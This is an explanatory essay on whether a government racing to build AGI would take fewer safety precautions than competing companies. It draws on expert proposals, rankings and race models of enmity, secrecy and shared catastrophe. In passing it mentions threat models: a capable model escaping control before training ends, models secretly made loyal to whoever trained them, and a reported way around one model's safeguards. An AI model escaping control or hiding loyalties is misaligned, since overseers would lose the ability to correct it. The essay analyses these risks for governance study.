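# Would a Government Racing to Build Advanced AI Cut Safety More Than Competing Companies?

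## The question and the three kinds of programme

Private companies, most of them American or Chinese, build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Governments buy, restrict and subsidise these systems, and increasingly treat them as instruments of national power. Some officials want a government to take charge of building them, so that it finishes ahead of a rival state. People who study AI governance disagree about whether such a government would take more or fewer precautions than competing companies do.

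It is not obvious which would cut safety more, because a state has stronger reasons than a company both to hurry and to be careful. If a company loses its market, its shareholders lose money and its engineers find other jobs. A state that expects to lose to an enemy might fear conquest or permanent subordination, and might accept a fair chance of a serious accident to avoid it. But such an accident could also kill the state's own citizens and wreck the economy it taxes, whereas a company can lose no more than its own value, however great the damage to others.

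In a *state-led race*, a government directs or owns AI development to gain an advantage over rival states. In a *corporate race*, companies compete for revenue, investment and staff. Those that train the most capable general-purpose models are called *frontier AI companies*. In a *hybrid programme*, the state sets the goal and carries much of the risk while companies do the work. Most real programmes are hybrids to some degree.

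The usual finishing line is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, count an actor as racing when the aim of getting there first is the main driver of its decisions about AI. On the view they criticise, the winner gains a *decisive strategic advantage*, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. They add that a race needs a definite end, which is why nobody speaks of a GDP race. By that standard, ordinary commercial competition is only loosely a race, since the company that comes second can still sell its product. But the leaders of frontier AI companies do not always talk like ordinary competitors, and both Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have argued that democracies must reach AGI before authoritarian states do.

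A prominent official call for a state-led race came in 2024, when the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission opened its *Recommendations* to Congress by proposing a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the Commission in 2000 to advise it on the security implications of trade with China, and is free to ignore the advice. The Commission proposed that Congress fund broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and that the secretary of defense give goods in the AI supply chain a "DX rating", the top priority in a system that lets defence orders go ahead of others at suppliers. Martina and Tong (2024), reporting for Reuters, noted that the Commission stressed public-private partnerships but gave no specific investment strategy. The proposal therefore combines a state-led goal with hybrid means, as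 the original Manhattan Project did.

The recommendation contains no condition about safety. This may be because it is only a few sentences long. Elsewhere in the same list, however, the Commission asked for an investigation into safety certificates for medical devices and consumer products from China.

### What precautions mean for advanced AI

Developers can test a model for dangerous abilities before they release it. They can contain it by limiting what it can reach and do while its behaviour is still uncertain. They can secure its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. And they can stay ready to delay, for months if necessary, when the tests go badly.

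Testing just before release comes too late for some dangers. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) points out that a thief could steal a model while its developer is still using it only in-house, and that a sufficiently capable model could escape control before its training ends. She wants the technical teams of any government project to report to its leaders at fixed intervals, after every set increase in computing power, and whenever a model shows an ability on a list agreed beforehand. She drew on company frameworks, which at the time called for new tests at every doubling of effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) at OpenAI, every fourfold increase at Anthropic and every sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. She also proposes thresholds beyond which work must halt, and a board of technical experts with legal power from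 Congress to block the training of a new model.

*Safety discipline* is the willingness and ability to find hazards, spend time and money on them, and stop when they are not under control. A developer can have the ability without the willingness, or the reverse. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the research organisation RAND that a company may be unable to keep its weights from a determined state without government help, so a government project could well beat any company on security. Security is also the precaution that most helps a developer stay ahead in the race, because a stolen model gives away the lead, whereas a delay shrinks it. A government might therefore guard its models very well but still be poor at pausing work on them.

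### Four comparisons in one

Comparing a state with a company involves four comparisons: whether the programme is publicly or privately owned, what it is for, how many rivals it has, and whether an independent regulator outside it has the power to inspect and stop it. Ownership is the most visible. Purpose affects what a programme has to achieve, since a weapon has to be ready before the enemy's, while a product has to satisfy customers who can go elsewhere. The number of rivals and the presence of a regulator can each change while the owner and purpose stay the same.

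A city-owned nuclear power station and a secret plutonium plant are both state-run, but they operate under very different conditions. An American city that runs a nuclear power station needs a licence from the same federal regulator as an investor-owned utility, and it sells its electricity openly to people who live nearby and vote. A plutonium plant of the 1940s made bomb material against a deadline, with no outside inspector. A good safety record at the power station is therefore evidence about public ownership under regulation, but hardly any evidence about a government in a hurry. If the plutonium plant had a disaster, state ownership, secrecy, haste or the lack of an outside inspector could each be to blame, and the disaster alone wouldn't show how much each contributed.

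| Case | Owner | Purpose | Rivals | Independent regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City-owned nuclear power station, United States | City | Electricity for sale | Few or none nearby | Yes, with power to shut it down |
| Secret plutonium plant, 1940s | State | Bomb material | An enemy state | None |
| Frontier AI company, United States, mid-2026 | Shareholders | Products, with some military and intelligence use | Several companies | No federal licensing; voluntary federal testing |
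| AGI programme that the Commission proposed | Left open | A lead over China | One named state | None mentioned |

The number of rivals needs particular care because a government takeover would probably change it too. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) treats it as a separate question. Merging all Western projects into one would reduce the racing among them, though perhaps not by much, since teams inside the single project could still race one another and regulation could temper a race between separate projects anyway. China might speed up in response, and it might be politically harder to slow down at the crucial moment if Washington had founded the project to beat China. Competition can also raise standards. Rival developers have reason to scrutinise each other's systems, to publish safety research to look responsible, and to build safer products to the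 extent that customers want them and can tell the difference.

A government can also reduce the number of rivals without seizing a company. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a US-led partnership of allied states and companies. Private developers could join it instead of training their own frontier models, and chip makers could sell it their most advanced chips first, or even exclusively. The number of leading projects would fall from perhaps four to perhaps one. The argument is that a project with a clear lead has less incentive to cut corners on safety. This holds only while the people running the project believe their lead is secure.

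### From private company to state ownership

At the private end of the scale, a company raises the money, trains the model and decides when to release it. American frontier AI companies still mostly work this way. According to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*, an executive order of June 2026 rejected any licensing of frontier models but created a voluntary channel for companies to give the government access 30 days before release. Around the same time, the government had Anthropic temporarily restrict access to a model, Fable 5, because of a reported way around its safeguards. No settled rule determined who had the authority to decide.

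When a government buys a company's AI for classified use, the company's programme becomes a little more like a state one. Anthropic had put its Claude models into classified government systems on the conditions that they not be used for mass domestic surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Early in 2026 the Pentagon objected to a supplier setting such limits. The outcome of that dispute bears directly on safety, even though ownership was never at issue, because it affects whether a developer can refuse to support a military use it considers dangerous.

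The next kind of programme is the government equity stake, which for AI developers is so far mostly under discussion. Reuters' *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI was discussing a 5% stake for the US government. A Senate bill described in the Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) goes much further. It would require certain AI companies to give half their equity, with voting rights and board seats, to a public fund. The White House had released no details of its own discussions by July 2026. The government has already invested $8.9 billion in the chip maker Intel, and it holds a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that gives it rights over major corporate decisions. The size of a stake is a poor guide to control, because a small one can carry a veto and a larger one may give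 the government no say over when a model is ready.

The *government-owned, contractor-operated* (GOCO) arrangement is further along, in which the state owns a plant and a company runs it under contract. The United States has long run nuclear weapons laboratories such as Los Alamos this way. The leading American AI developers were still privately owned in mid-2026, so they do not fit this arrangement.

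Full nationalisation lies at the far end of the range, and experts have argued at length for and against it. A national project could absorb existing developers or start afresh under public ownership; *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists both options, along with public-private partnership. A government may also be able to get much the same result without buying anyone out. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the Defense Production Act, read literally, lets the president control the distribution of materials and services essential to national defence. Using it to monopolise computing power would in effect ban frontier training anywhere else, though lawyers dispute whether the Act allows this.

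China is harder to classify. The Cairo Review describes "state steering", in which the authorities shape private developers through procurement, standards, registration rules and the allocation of computing power, and seldom need to own them. The state also invests in AI firms. The Congressional Research Service cites a study of Chinese AI firms that had both state and private venture capital, which found that 71% got the state's money first. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) considers the free distribution of Chinese models a deliberate strategy "backed by state policy and capital". The accounts differ on military ties. The Cairo Review finds no evidence that Chinese AI developers are deeply involved in the country's military industry, while the committee devotes an annex to the developer Zhipu and the Chinese army's cyberspace force.

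Sorting these programmes by ownership alone would therefore misclassify most of them. Who can order a release, a delay or a halt is more informative, but in a hybrid programme that may be unclear even to the people inside it.

### The evidence available

Nobody has yet observed an openly state-led race to AGI from start to finish, so nearly all the evidence is indirect. Expert argument can identify what might make a government project more careful or more reckless, but not how large those effects would be. Mathematical race models can show which assumptions lead competitors to skimp on safety, and whether an extra rival or a more hostile one does more harm, but their results depend on numbers that no one has for AI. The economics of liability predicts how much care to expect from an injurer who won't have to pay for all the harm they cause. Statutes and secrecy rules show which outsiders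 may inspect a programme, but not how its staff behave when unobserved.

Statistics on public and private operators, above all in nuclear power, come closest to isolating the effect of ownership, because both kinds of operator sell the same product under the same regulator. For the same reason, they provide little evidence about secret work against an enemy. Spaceflight offers accident records for state agencies and private companies using one technology, but the number of flights is small. Nuclear weapons plants resemble a state-led race much more closely in purpose and secrecy, and contractors ran some of them, so they are the best precedent for hybrids. But there are few such cases, and historians have studied them largely because things went wrong. Military safety engineering is a useful check on that bias, because some armed forces have kept very dangerous equipment under tight control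 for decades.

The only evidence about AI itself is how governments and AI companies acted in 2025 and 2026, including whom they employed to judge technical risk. Companies did nearly all the building in those two years, so this evidence is a far better test of the corporate race and the early hybrids than of a government in sole charge.

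## Arguments and expert judgment about a single government project

People who want a government to take over the development of advanced AI have different reasons. Some think companies can neither keep the technology from foreign spies nor slow down together. Others distrust the companies' owners and would still want a takeover if there were no foreign rival.

### The case for state control

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the national-security case for a government project in *The Project*, a chapter of his *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people, to be mainly a weapon at first, and thinks a lead of a few months could decide a war. He also thinks no company could keep it from Chinese spies without help from the intelligence agencies, and that a developer's precautions would do little good once a foreign government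 had a copy, because that government would choose its own precautions.

He also wants a "sane chain of command", because a chief executive in sole control of superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Courts, elections and generals who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American state, whereas the special governance structures of AI companies, he writes, collapsed the first time they faced a test. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in 2023 and had to take him back within days.

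His main safety argument is about coordination. Western developers may need to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but a company that did this alone would fall behind its domestic rivals. A merged project could do it with one order. He doubts that regulation could do the same, because he expects the situation to change weekly in the critical year.

Aschenbrenner's own example shows that the choice would still be hard. Tests of whether a model is under control are ambiguous, and the project's leaders must decide whether to delay the next training run by three months while intelligence reports indicate that China has stolen the model and is racing ahead. A single chain of command would settle who decides, but it wouldn't give that person a new reason to delay, and the report about China would be a strong reason not to. Aschenbrenner admits he isn't confident that a government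 project would handle such decisions competently, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

He predicts a hybrid programme rather than literal nationalisation, perhaps a joint venture of AI companies, cloud providers and the government. The companies would work with the government roughly as Boeing or Lockheed Martin does with the Pentagon. By his own account, this would be an unusually private way to build a weapon of mass destruction, since American companies make components for nuclear weapons but are never allowed to possess a finished one.

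The journalist Spencer Ackerman (2026), in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, wants the government to seize the AI companies and pay their owners nothing, which he calls "a sovereignty question". He objects to a bill that Anthropic drafted. As he reads it, the bill would let regulators block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. He also cites an Anthropic researcher, Evan Hubinger, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and still works at the company. Ackerman argues that outsiders cannot tell whether such warnings are sincere or meant to impress investors, because they cannot see into the companies.

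Ackerman proposes using the Defense Production Act. In an earlier article for his newsletter, *How To Expropriate An Artificial Intelligence Oligarchy* (2025), he conceded that the Act might not allow outright nationalisation. The Supreme Court stopped President Truman from seizing the steel industry in 1952, and a year later Congress let the president's power to requisition property under the Act lapse. Ackerman suggested waiting until the companies need a bailout, then imposing nearly confiscatory terms, with the military in operational control of the data centres while the owners sue. He wrote that he had no full programme for what would follow. The article argues for democratic control, but a democratic government could still rush, and the article doesn't discuss how the new owner would test a model or decide to stop training one.

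*If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) comes closer to a plan for a slower public developer. If the companies fail financially, Schneier and Sanders would have the government turn the research side into something like national laboratories under congressional oversight, and run the computing side like a water or electricity utility. Scientific cooperation would replace the companies' competing training runs, and the laboratories would aim at useful products instead of AGI. This plan would end both private ownership and the race, whereas Aschenbrenner's project would continue the race under government control. An argument that public ownership is safer under one of these plans therefore doesn't carry over to the other.

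### The case against a secret or state-owned project

By June 2026 even some opponents of nationalisation thought it was gaining ground. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, said that "the momentum is on the side of people who want to nationalize" (Fortune, 2026). In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026), Adam Thierer responds to the proposals then circulating. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, where the government owns the companies outright, and "soft" forms such as equity stakes and profit-sharing.

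Thierer sees markets as a process of discovery, in which many firms try different ideas and most people learn only afterwards which ones work. Under government ownership, officials would have to choose in advance which firms and technical approaches to support. He would rather address the risks through general taxes and regulations. He mostly worries about innovation, competition and free speech, but a similar argument applies to safety. Nobody yet knows which methods will keep very capable AI under control, and a single project that backed the wrong one would have no domestic competitor trying another. However, when companies experiment with a dangerous technology, their failures may harm other people.

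Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, object to a government AI project modelled on the Manhattan Project. Matt Chessen is a former diplomat at RAND, and Craig Martell was the Pentagon's first chief digital and AI officer. They compare the Manhattan Project with the Apollo programme. Each cost about 0.4% of American GDP a year, equivalent to about $100 billion today, but the Manhattan Project was secret, military and devoted to a single weapon, while Apollo was public and civilian.

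They expect a secret AGI project to concentrate power and destroy public trust. They note that nuclear power lost the public's trust after causing 11 deaths in the United States in 70 years, partly because people associated it with the bomb. They also fear that the project would provoke a militarised race, which the United States might lose. Frontier training needs enormous amounts of electricity, and China planned 150 new reactors between 2020 and 2035 and was adding generating capacity five times as fast as the United States.

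They disagree with Aschenbrenner most deeply about what the winner would gain. They consider it "dangerous and misguided" to think of AGI as a wonder weapon that brings decisive strategic advantage merely by existing. They compare it to a general-purpose technology, which most benefits the countries that apply it best. If they are right, a government that finishes a few months late loses little and has time to test, but if Aschenbrenner is right, that delay could lose it a war. An Apollo-style programme would also spend heavily on safety research and on diplomacy with China. Still, Apollo was a race against the Soviet Union, so openness and civilian management don't remove the pressure of a deadline.

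### Would a merger reduce racing?

The effect of a merger on racing depends largely on China. Forethought argues that the further ahead the United States is, the less it risks by pausing, so speeding up American development now could leave more time for safety later. That time would be most valuable between human-level AI and superintelligence, when the danger of losing control first becomes extreme. A merger would pool the West's computing power, which should speed up the project.

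As a hypothetical example, suppose the United States is 12 months ahead of China, and merging its developers into one project saves it six months. Its lead grows to 18 months, and it could spend the extra six on testing and still be as far ahead as before. But if China responds by merging its own developers and saves eight months, the American lead shrinks to ten months, which leaves less time for safety than the 12 months the competing companies had.

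Several other effects make the overall result harder to judge. A large government project would probably be more bureaucratic than the companies and might produce fewer new ideas. China might try to slow it down, for instance by blockading Taiwan, on which the supply of advanced chips depends. A single project should be harder to steal from, but it would be a more tempting target. A longer lead improves safety only if the project's leaders are willing to use the extra time for it.

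The domestic benefit of a merger depends on what it would replace. The benefit would be small if the alternative is a group of well-regulated companies competing to appear the safest, but it could be large if regulation fails. Forethought thinks this kind of regulation is feasible, but says its conclusion could be wrong if it isn't. The conclusion could also be wrong if China lacks the chips to speed up much, in which case the merger would lengthen the American lead after all.

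Forethought therefore calls the net effect unclear. It still leans against centralising, mainly because that would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell their best models to keep up with one another, while a single project could keep its best models to itself. Fewer outside experts would then be able to notice malpractice, or a model secretly made loyal to whoever trained it. The government could promise to share access and accept checks, but it could break that promise more easily than a company could stop selling its products.

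This preference rests partly on the authors' estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, which is lower than many in their field think. A reader who thinks it much higher could accept the whole analysis of racing and still prefer a single project, if only because only one project would need to be shut down. The authors also think that how the arrangement is designed matters more than the number of projects. A central project might do only the initial training and safety tests and then share its models with private companies, or several companies might need a central body's approval before training a significantly more capable model.

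### The failures that specialists expect

Hastings-Woodhouse asks how to make a centralised project safer, without taking a position on whether the United States should centralise. Her recommendations indicate how she and the specialists she interviewed expect such a project to fail. She describes the interviews as "semi-structured", which normally means a list of topics with freedom to follow up. She doesn't give the number of interviewees, their names or the questions, so a reader can't tell whether a recommendation came from one person or from most of them.

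She announces four priorities for the project but gives only three. It should keep assessing how hard it is to make AI behave as intended, keep open the option of abandoning the race, and plan from the start for what happens after AGI. A project that exists to win a race will find it hard to keep open the option of abandoning it.

Her seven safety features start with ways for staff to raise concerns. Technical staff would report dangerous abilities through an emergency channel modelled on CRITIC, an American system for urgent intelligence. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time such intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one. Staff who disagree with a decision could put their case to a panel through a representative, because fear of retaliation has often kept people from using existing dissent channels.

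The second feature is a set of rules for pausing. Any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota production line can stop the line by pulling a cord, but a longer pause would need approval from more senior people. Before each new stage, the developers would have to present positive evidence of safety to the project's board, and they could proceed only if a supermajority of the board approved.

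The third feature is that board, which civilians would lead. Hastings-Woodhouse contrasts its binding powers with the advisory roles of two other groups. In the Manhattan Project, four physicists advised the committee on atomic policy but were not full members. Today, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board makes recommendations that the Energy Department must answer but may reject. Fourth, she wants auditors inside the project and a separate team that only estimates risk, so that people with a schedule to meet don't also decide how dangerous the work is.

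The fifth feature is a body, separate from the builders, that would assess foreign progress and plan for crises. The builders might otherwise exaggerate a rival's progress to justify going faster. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that much of their haste had come from wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. The sixth feature is a research programme on verifying treaties, so that an agreed slowdown would be possible. The seventh is a plan for AI systems that do AI research, with a limit on how much they may accelerate it. She notes that if these systems made development 30 times faster, human reviewers might need to work at least 30 times as many hours to keep up.

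Many of these failures could also happen in companies, where staff keep quiet and managers underrate risks too. But in a state project, fear of an enemy is more likely to distort estimates of danger, and secrecy is more likely to make those estimates hard to challenge.

Hastings-Woodhouse also argues that only a single project could set one threshold for pausing without worrying that a less careful domestic company would overtake it. Anthropic's safety policy of October 2024, by contrast, allowed the company to lower its own safeguards if a less cautious developer was pulling ahead. Yet she warns that a state project might accept some risk of catastrophe for fear of a foreign adversary, which would be the same exception, but between countries rather than companies. She believes her rules would probably delay AGI and that the project should accept the delay.

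### Companies, one state or an alliance

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield compares three possible developers: private companies, a single national government, and his proposed US-led partnership, a hybrid programme involving several allied governments. He ranks them on seven properties, with 1 as the best.

| Property | What it means | Companies | One state | Allied partnership |
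|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate | People widely accept it as fair, and it shares the benefits | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure | It can prevent theft of the model | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | It deploys nothing before rigorous testing | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Non-adversarial | It avoids harmful racing | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Peaceful | It does not provoke instability or war | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Not prone to misuse | Its owner is unlikely to abuse it | 2 | 3 | 1 |
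| Feasible | It could actually happen | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield ranks a national project above companies on safety. He reasons that companies face pressure from competitors, shareholders and shrinking cash reserves, and don't have to bear all the consequences of the harm they might do, while a state bears more of them. But he also ranks the national project last on racing, because other states would fear it and might race in response, which could lead to shortcuts on security or safety. A strong enough foreign response might outweigh the state's greater reason for care, but the rankings don't include magnitudes, so they can't show how strong it would have to be.

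Belfield ranks the allied partnership first for safety, partly because it would have a larger lead over everyone else. Belfield also expects it to make better decisions, since allies and companies would want evidence before committing money and could withdraw if they disliked what they saw. During the Manhattan Project, by contrast, the government hid the spending from the cabinet, the vice president and Congress. A partnership would also find it harder to start a training run in secret, which might reassure adversaries.

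However, it is doubtful that the allies could do much to restrain the project. Belfield thinks the United States would probably make the final decisions after notifying or consulting the others. An ally that objected to a risky training run could leave, but the run might go ahead without it. The partnership also ranks last for feasibility, and the companies rank first only because they already exist.

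### Limits of these judgments

These arguments and judgments all come from a small number of people who chose to write about the subject, several of whom share colleagues and assumptions. Belfield's ranking is one researcher's judgment, and he says he wants to contribute to the debate rather than settle it. Forethought calls its analysis a rough research note. The writers are also judging different institutions. Aschenbrenner imagines a wartime consortium, Ackerman a confiscated industry, and Schneier and Sanders a public laboratory that has given up pursuing AGI, so some of their apparent disagreements would disappear if they discussed a single design.

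None of them can cite a government AGI project that has succeeded or failed. Aschenbrenner did give dates for his prediction, expecting the project to be under way between late 2026 and 2028. If that happens, it will confirm his view of how governments respond to a technology that frightens them, but it won't show that they are more careful with it than a company would be, as he hoped.

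## Race models: number of rivals, enmity and the size of the prize

Belfield's rankings could not show whether a state's extra reason for care outweighs the extra racing it provokes. Economists and political scientists have quantified such effects in mathematical models of races. These models can show, for example, how hostile two states would have to be before they took fewer precautions than five competing companies.

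### How rivalry limits precautions

Much of the later work builds on a model from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*, so a safety level of 0.7 leaves a 30% risk of disaster.

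Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − *e*, where *e* is *enmity*, or how much worse a team finds a rival's safe victory than its own. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an enmity of 1 finds a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader is ahead of the follower by *d*. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the follower can overtake it only by choosing a safety level just below *s* − *d*. That is also the follower's expected payoff from overtaking, since it is the chance that its own AI turns out safe. If the follower lets the leader win, it gets (1 − *e*)*s* instead. It is indifferent between the two when

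*s* − *d* = (1 − *e*)*s*, which gives *s* = *d*/*e*.

The leader can stay ahead with a safety level of at most *d*/*e*, its lead divided by enmity, or with complete safety if its lead is larger than *e*. If it took more precautions than this, the follower would gain by cutting its own and overtaking. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. With a lead of 0.2, the leader's safety level can be at most 0.5 if enmity is 0.4, but only 0.25 if enmity is 0.8. The follower never has to overtake, because the threat is enough to keep the leader's precautions down.

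### Two hostile states and five companies

Extra rivals make the race more dangerous by narrowing the average gap between the two most capable teams. If capabilities are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, that gap is 1/(*n* + 1) for *n* teams, which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. The table compares two states with five companies, using invented enmity values. Each state sees the other's victory as a disaster, while the companies mind losing less because a company that comes second can still sell its product.

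| Race | Enmity | Average gap | Safety at the average gap | Safety averaged over all gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two states | 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Five companies, mild rivalry | 0.3 | 0.17 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Five companies, stronger rivalry | 0.6 | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

The fourth column divides the average gap by enmity. This overstates the safety of the mildly competitive companies. Safety can't exceed 1, so races with a very large lead can't make up for those with a tiny one. The last column uses Armstrong and colleagues' formula, which averages over every possible gap.

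In the model, five companies are safer than two bitterly hostile states if the companies' enmity is below about 0.5, and less safe if it is above that. If the states' enmity were about 0.65 instead of 1, they would be as safe as the mildly competitive companies. The model therefore doesn't show whether states or companies are safer in general, because nobody can measure enmity and a modest change in it reverses the order.

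A hybrid programme could do better or worse than either. If two rival governments each merge their companies, there are two teams with high enmity, as in the first row. But a government might keep several contractors competing and give them all a national mission, combining many rivals with high enmity. Five teams with an enmity of 1 have an average safety of only 0.17. This probably exaggerates the danger, because Armstrong and colleagues give every team the same enmity towards every other, whereas contractors might be hostile to the foreign programme but not to one another.

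Shortcuts are also less likely to decide the race when teams differ more in ability. If capabilities ranged from 0 to 2, average safety would rise from 0.33 to 0.58 for the two states and from 0.49 to 0.69 for the mildly competitive companies. The companies would still be safer, but by a smaller margin.

### What the enmity number includes

Enmity compares what a team loses if a rival wins safely with what it loses in a disaster. A state that expects to be conquered if a rival wins has a lot to lose from that outcome. But it also has a lot to lose from a disaster, which would kill its citizens, and this lowers its enmity. A start-up that would go bankrupt if it lost the market, and could do no worse than go bankrupt after an accident, has an enmity near 1 in financial terms, though its staff would presumably still prefer bankruptcy to human extinction. So companies don't necessarily have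 low enmity just because they aren't military enemies.

The size of the prize affects the first loss. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) notes that even bitter rivals are unlikely to cut many corners to develop a new fighter jet, because the second state to build one is only slightly worse off than the first. Coming second is much worse when the technology gives the winner a decisive strategic advantage. If Chessen and Martell are right that AGI would not give such an advantage, and the governments involved agree, a state-led race would have much lower enmity than the first row of the table assumes.

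### When everyone suffers from the same catastrophe

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When more firms share the same total resources, they put more of them into speed, and the resulting AGI is more likely to be catastrophic. Once the market passes a critical size, firms keep racing even though they expect achieving AGI to do them more harm than good.

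Dziuda explained why in an article by her university's public policy school, UChicago Harris (2026). The firm that caused a catastrophe would suffer an additional loss, but the catastrophe would hurt everyone else too, including firms that had stayed out of the race. A firm might as well take part and hope to win.

Suppose a safe victory is worth 10 to a company, and there is a 40% chance of catastrophe whoever wins. A catastrophe costs every company 20 and costs the one responsible another 5. Winning is then worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 25 = −4, and a rival's victory is worth −0.4 × 20 = −8. Winning is less bad, so the company races. The shared loss of 20 is in both sums, so it wouldn't affect the choice even if it were 2,000. The additional loss applies only if the company wins, and if it were more than 15, the company would rather let its rival win.

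*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) applies the same reasoning to geopolitical rivals and concludes that they deploy AGI early however large the catastrophe might be. This weakens Belfield's argument that a state would take more care because it bears more of the harm. If an AI catastrophe would be global, a state's citizens would suffer just as much from a foreign accident as from a domestic one. The argument works better for smaller accidents, such as a failure that wrecks the builder's own power grid. A state could avoid that loss by letting its rival go first, whereas a company might escape much of the loss even if it caused the accident.

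The shared loss cancels out only if a catastrophe is equally likely whoever wins. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a team's own precautions change that likelihood, so a team that fears disaster more takes more care. A government might also think its rival is more reckless than itself and conclude that racing is the safe choice, and its rival could conclude the same.

In the Chicago model, a government project that put safety ahead of speed could lead private competitors to be more cautious, as could a company that credibly committed to going slowly. Where there are few competitors, giving each of them more resources can also make the race safer, because they can invest in both speed and safety. A rich national project with few rivals might be safer for the same reason. But a government that founded its project to beat China would not be the cautious entrant that Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues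 describe.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tries to separate the effect of competing for a prize from the effect of each company ignoring the harm it does to others. He models three AI companies during the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common limit on the computing power they use for research, chosen for their joint benefit, would extend the period to 69 months and cut the chance to about 4%. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the difference, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the two causes. It explains 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25% instead of 75%.

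These percentages depend heavily on how Gan set up the model. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumed that racing companies put half their computing power into research, and chose the strength of the contest that would make them do so. The result is therefore an estimate of how strong the contest must be if companies race that fast, not evidence that they do. Still, if the prize is the larger cause, making developers pay for accidents would leave much of the problem in place. Even more of it would remain in a state-led race for decisive strategic advantage, where the prize is bigger.

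### Secrecy and what rivals know

Armstrong and colleagues also found that competitors can take less care when they know more about who is ahead. Two states with an enmity of 1 choose a safety level of 0.5 if neither knows even its own capability, compared with an average of 0.33 if both know both capabilities. A state that doesn't know whether it is ahead can't tell whether a shortcut would win it the race, so it is less tempted to take one.

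In their model, however, the team with the higher score always wins, even if its lead is small. Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck, and use the term *decisiveness* for how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory. Decisiveness is low when progress depends on an unpredictable discovery and high when it depends mostly on doing more of something that already works.

Learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. If competitors discover that they are far apart, the laggard has little to gain from cutting corners, but if they discover that they are close, both cut corners sharply. The second effect dominates when decisiveness is high, which makes openness more dangerous than secrecy. Otherwise, openness is safer. In the main example, with an enmity of 0.9, openness becomes the more dangerous option at roughly the point where a performance lead of 0.1 gives a 65%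 chance of winning.

They illustrate this with Cold War history. In the late 1950s the Soviet Union exaggerated its stock of intercontinental missiles without offering proof, and the US Air Force estimated that the Soviets would have hundreds by 1959. The United States hurried to catch up, then learned in 1961 that the Soviet Union had four missiles to its own 40. Soviet secrecy had helped to cause a race that honest disclosure might have prevented. Disclosure can also speed up a race. The launch of Sputnik in 1957 showed publicly that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close contest, and the United States responded by speeding up a satellite programme that it had not treated as urgent. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without setting off a race with its rivals.

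These cases show the mechanisms are plausible, but the researchers chose them to illustrate the model, so they don't test it. For a secret AI programme, the model implies that concealment is most dangerous early on, when nobody knows which methods will work and a rival might think it is far behind. Near the end of a close race, concealment could prevent a final sprint, but only if the rival had no spies and did not assume the worst.

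The models so far give each competitor one decision, but real competitors can watch each other and respond. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that keep choosing how fast to advance while safety research improves at a steady rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what safety research can handle, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

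The firms can restrain each other without any agreement. If one pulls ahead, the other races until it draws level, so pulling ahead brings only a temporary advantage. Two level firms may therefore both prefer to pause until safety research catches up. They race if the danger is low. If it is high, always racing is no longer a stable strategy, but pausing when level still is. When the danger is moderate, either can happen, and the firms may race simply because each expects the other to.

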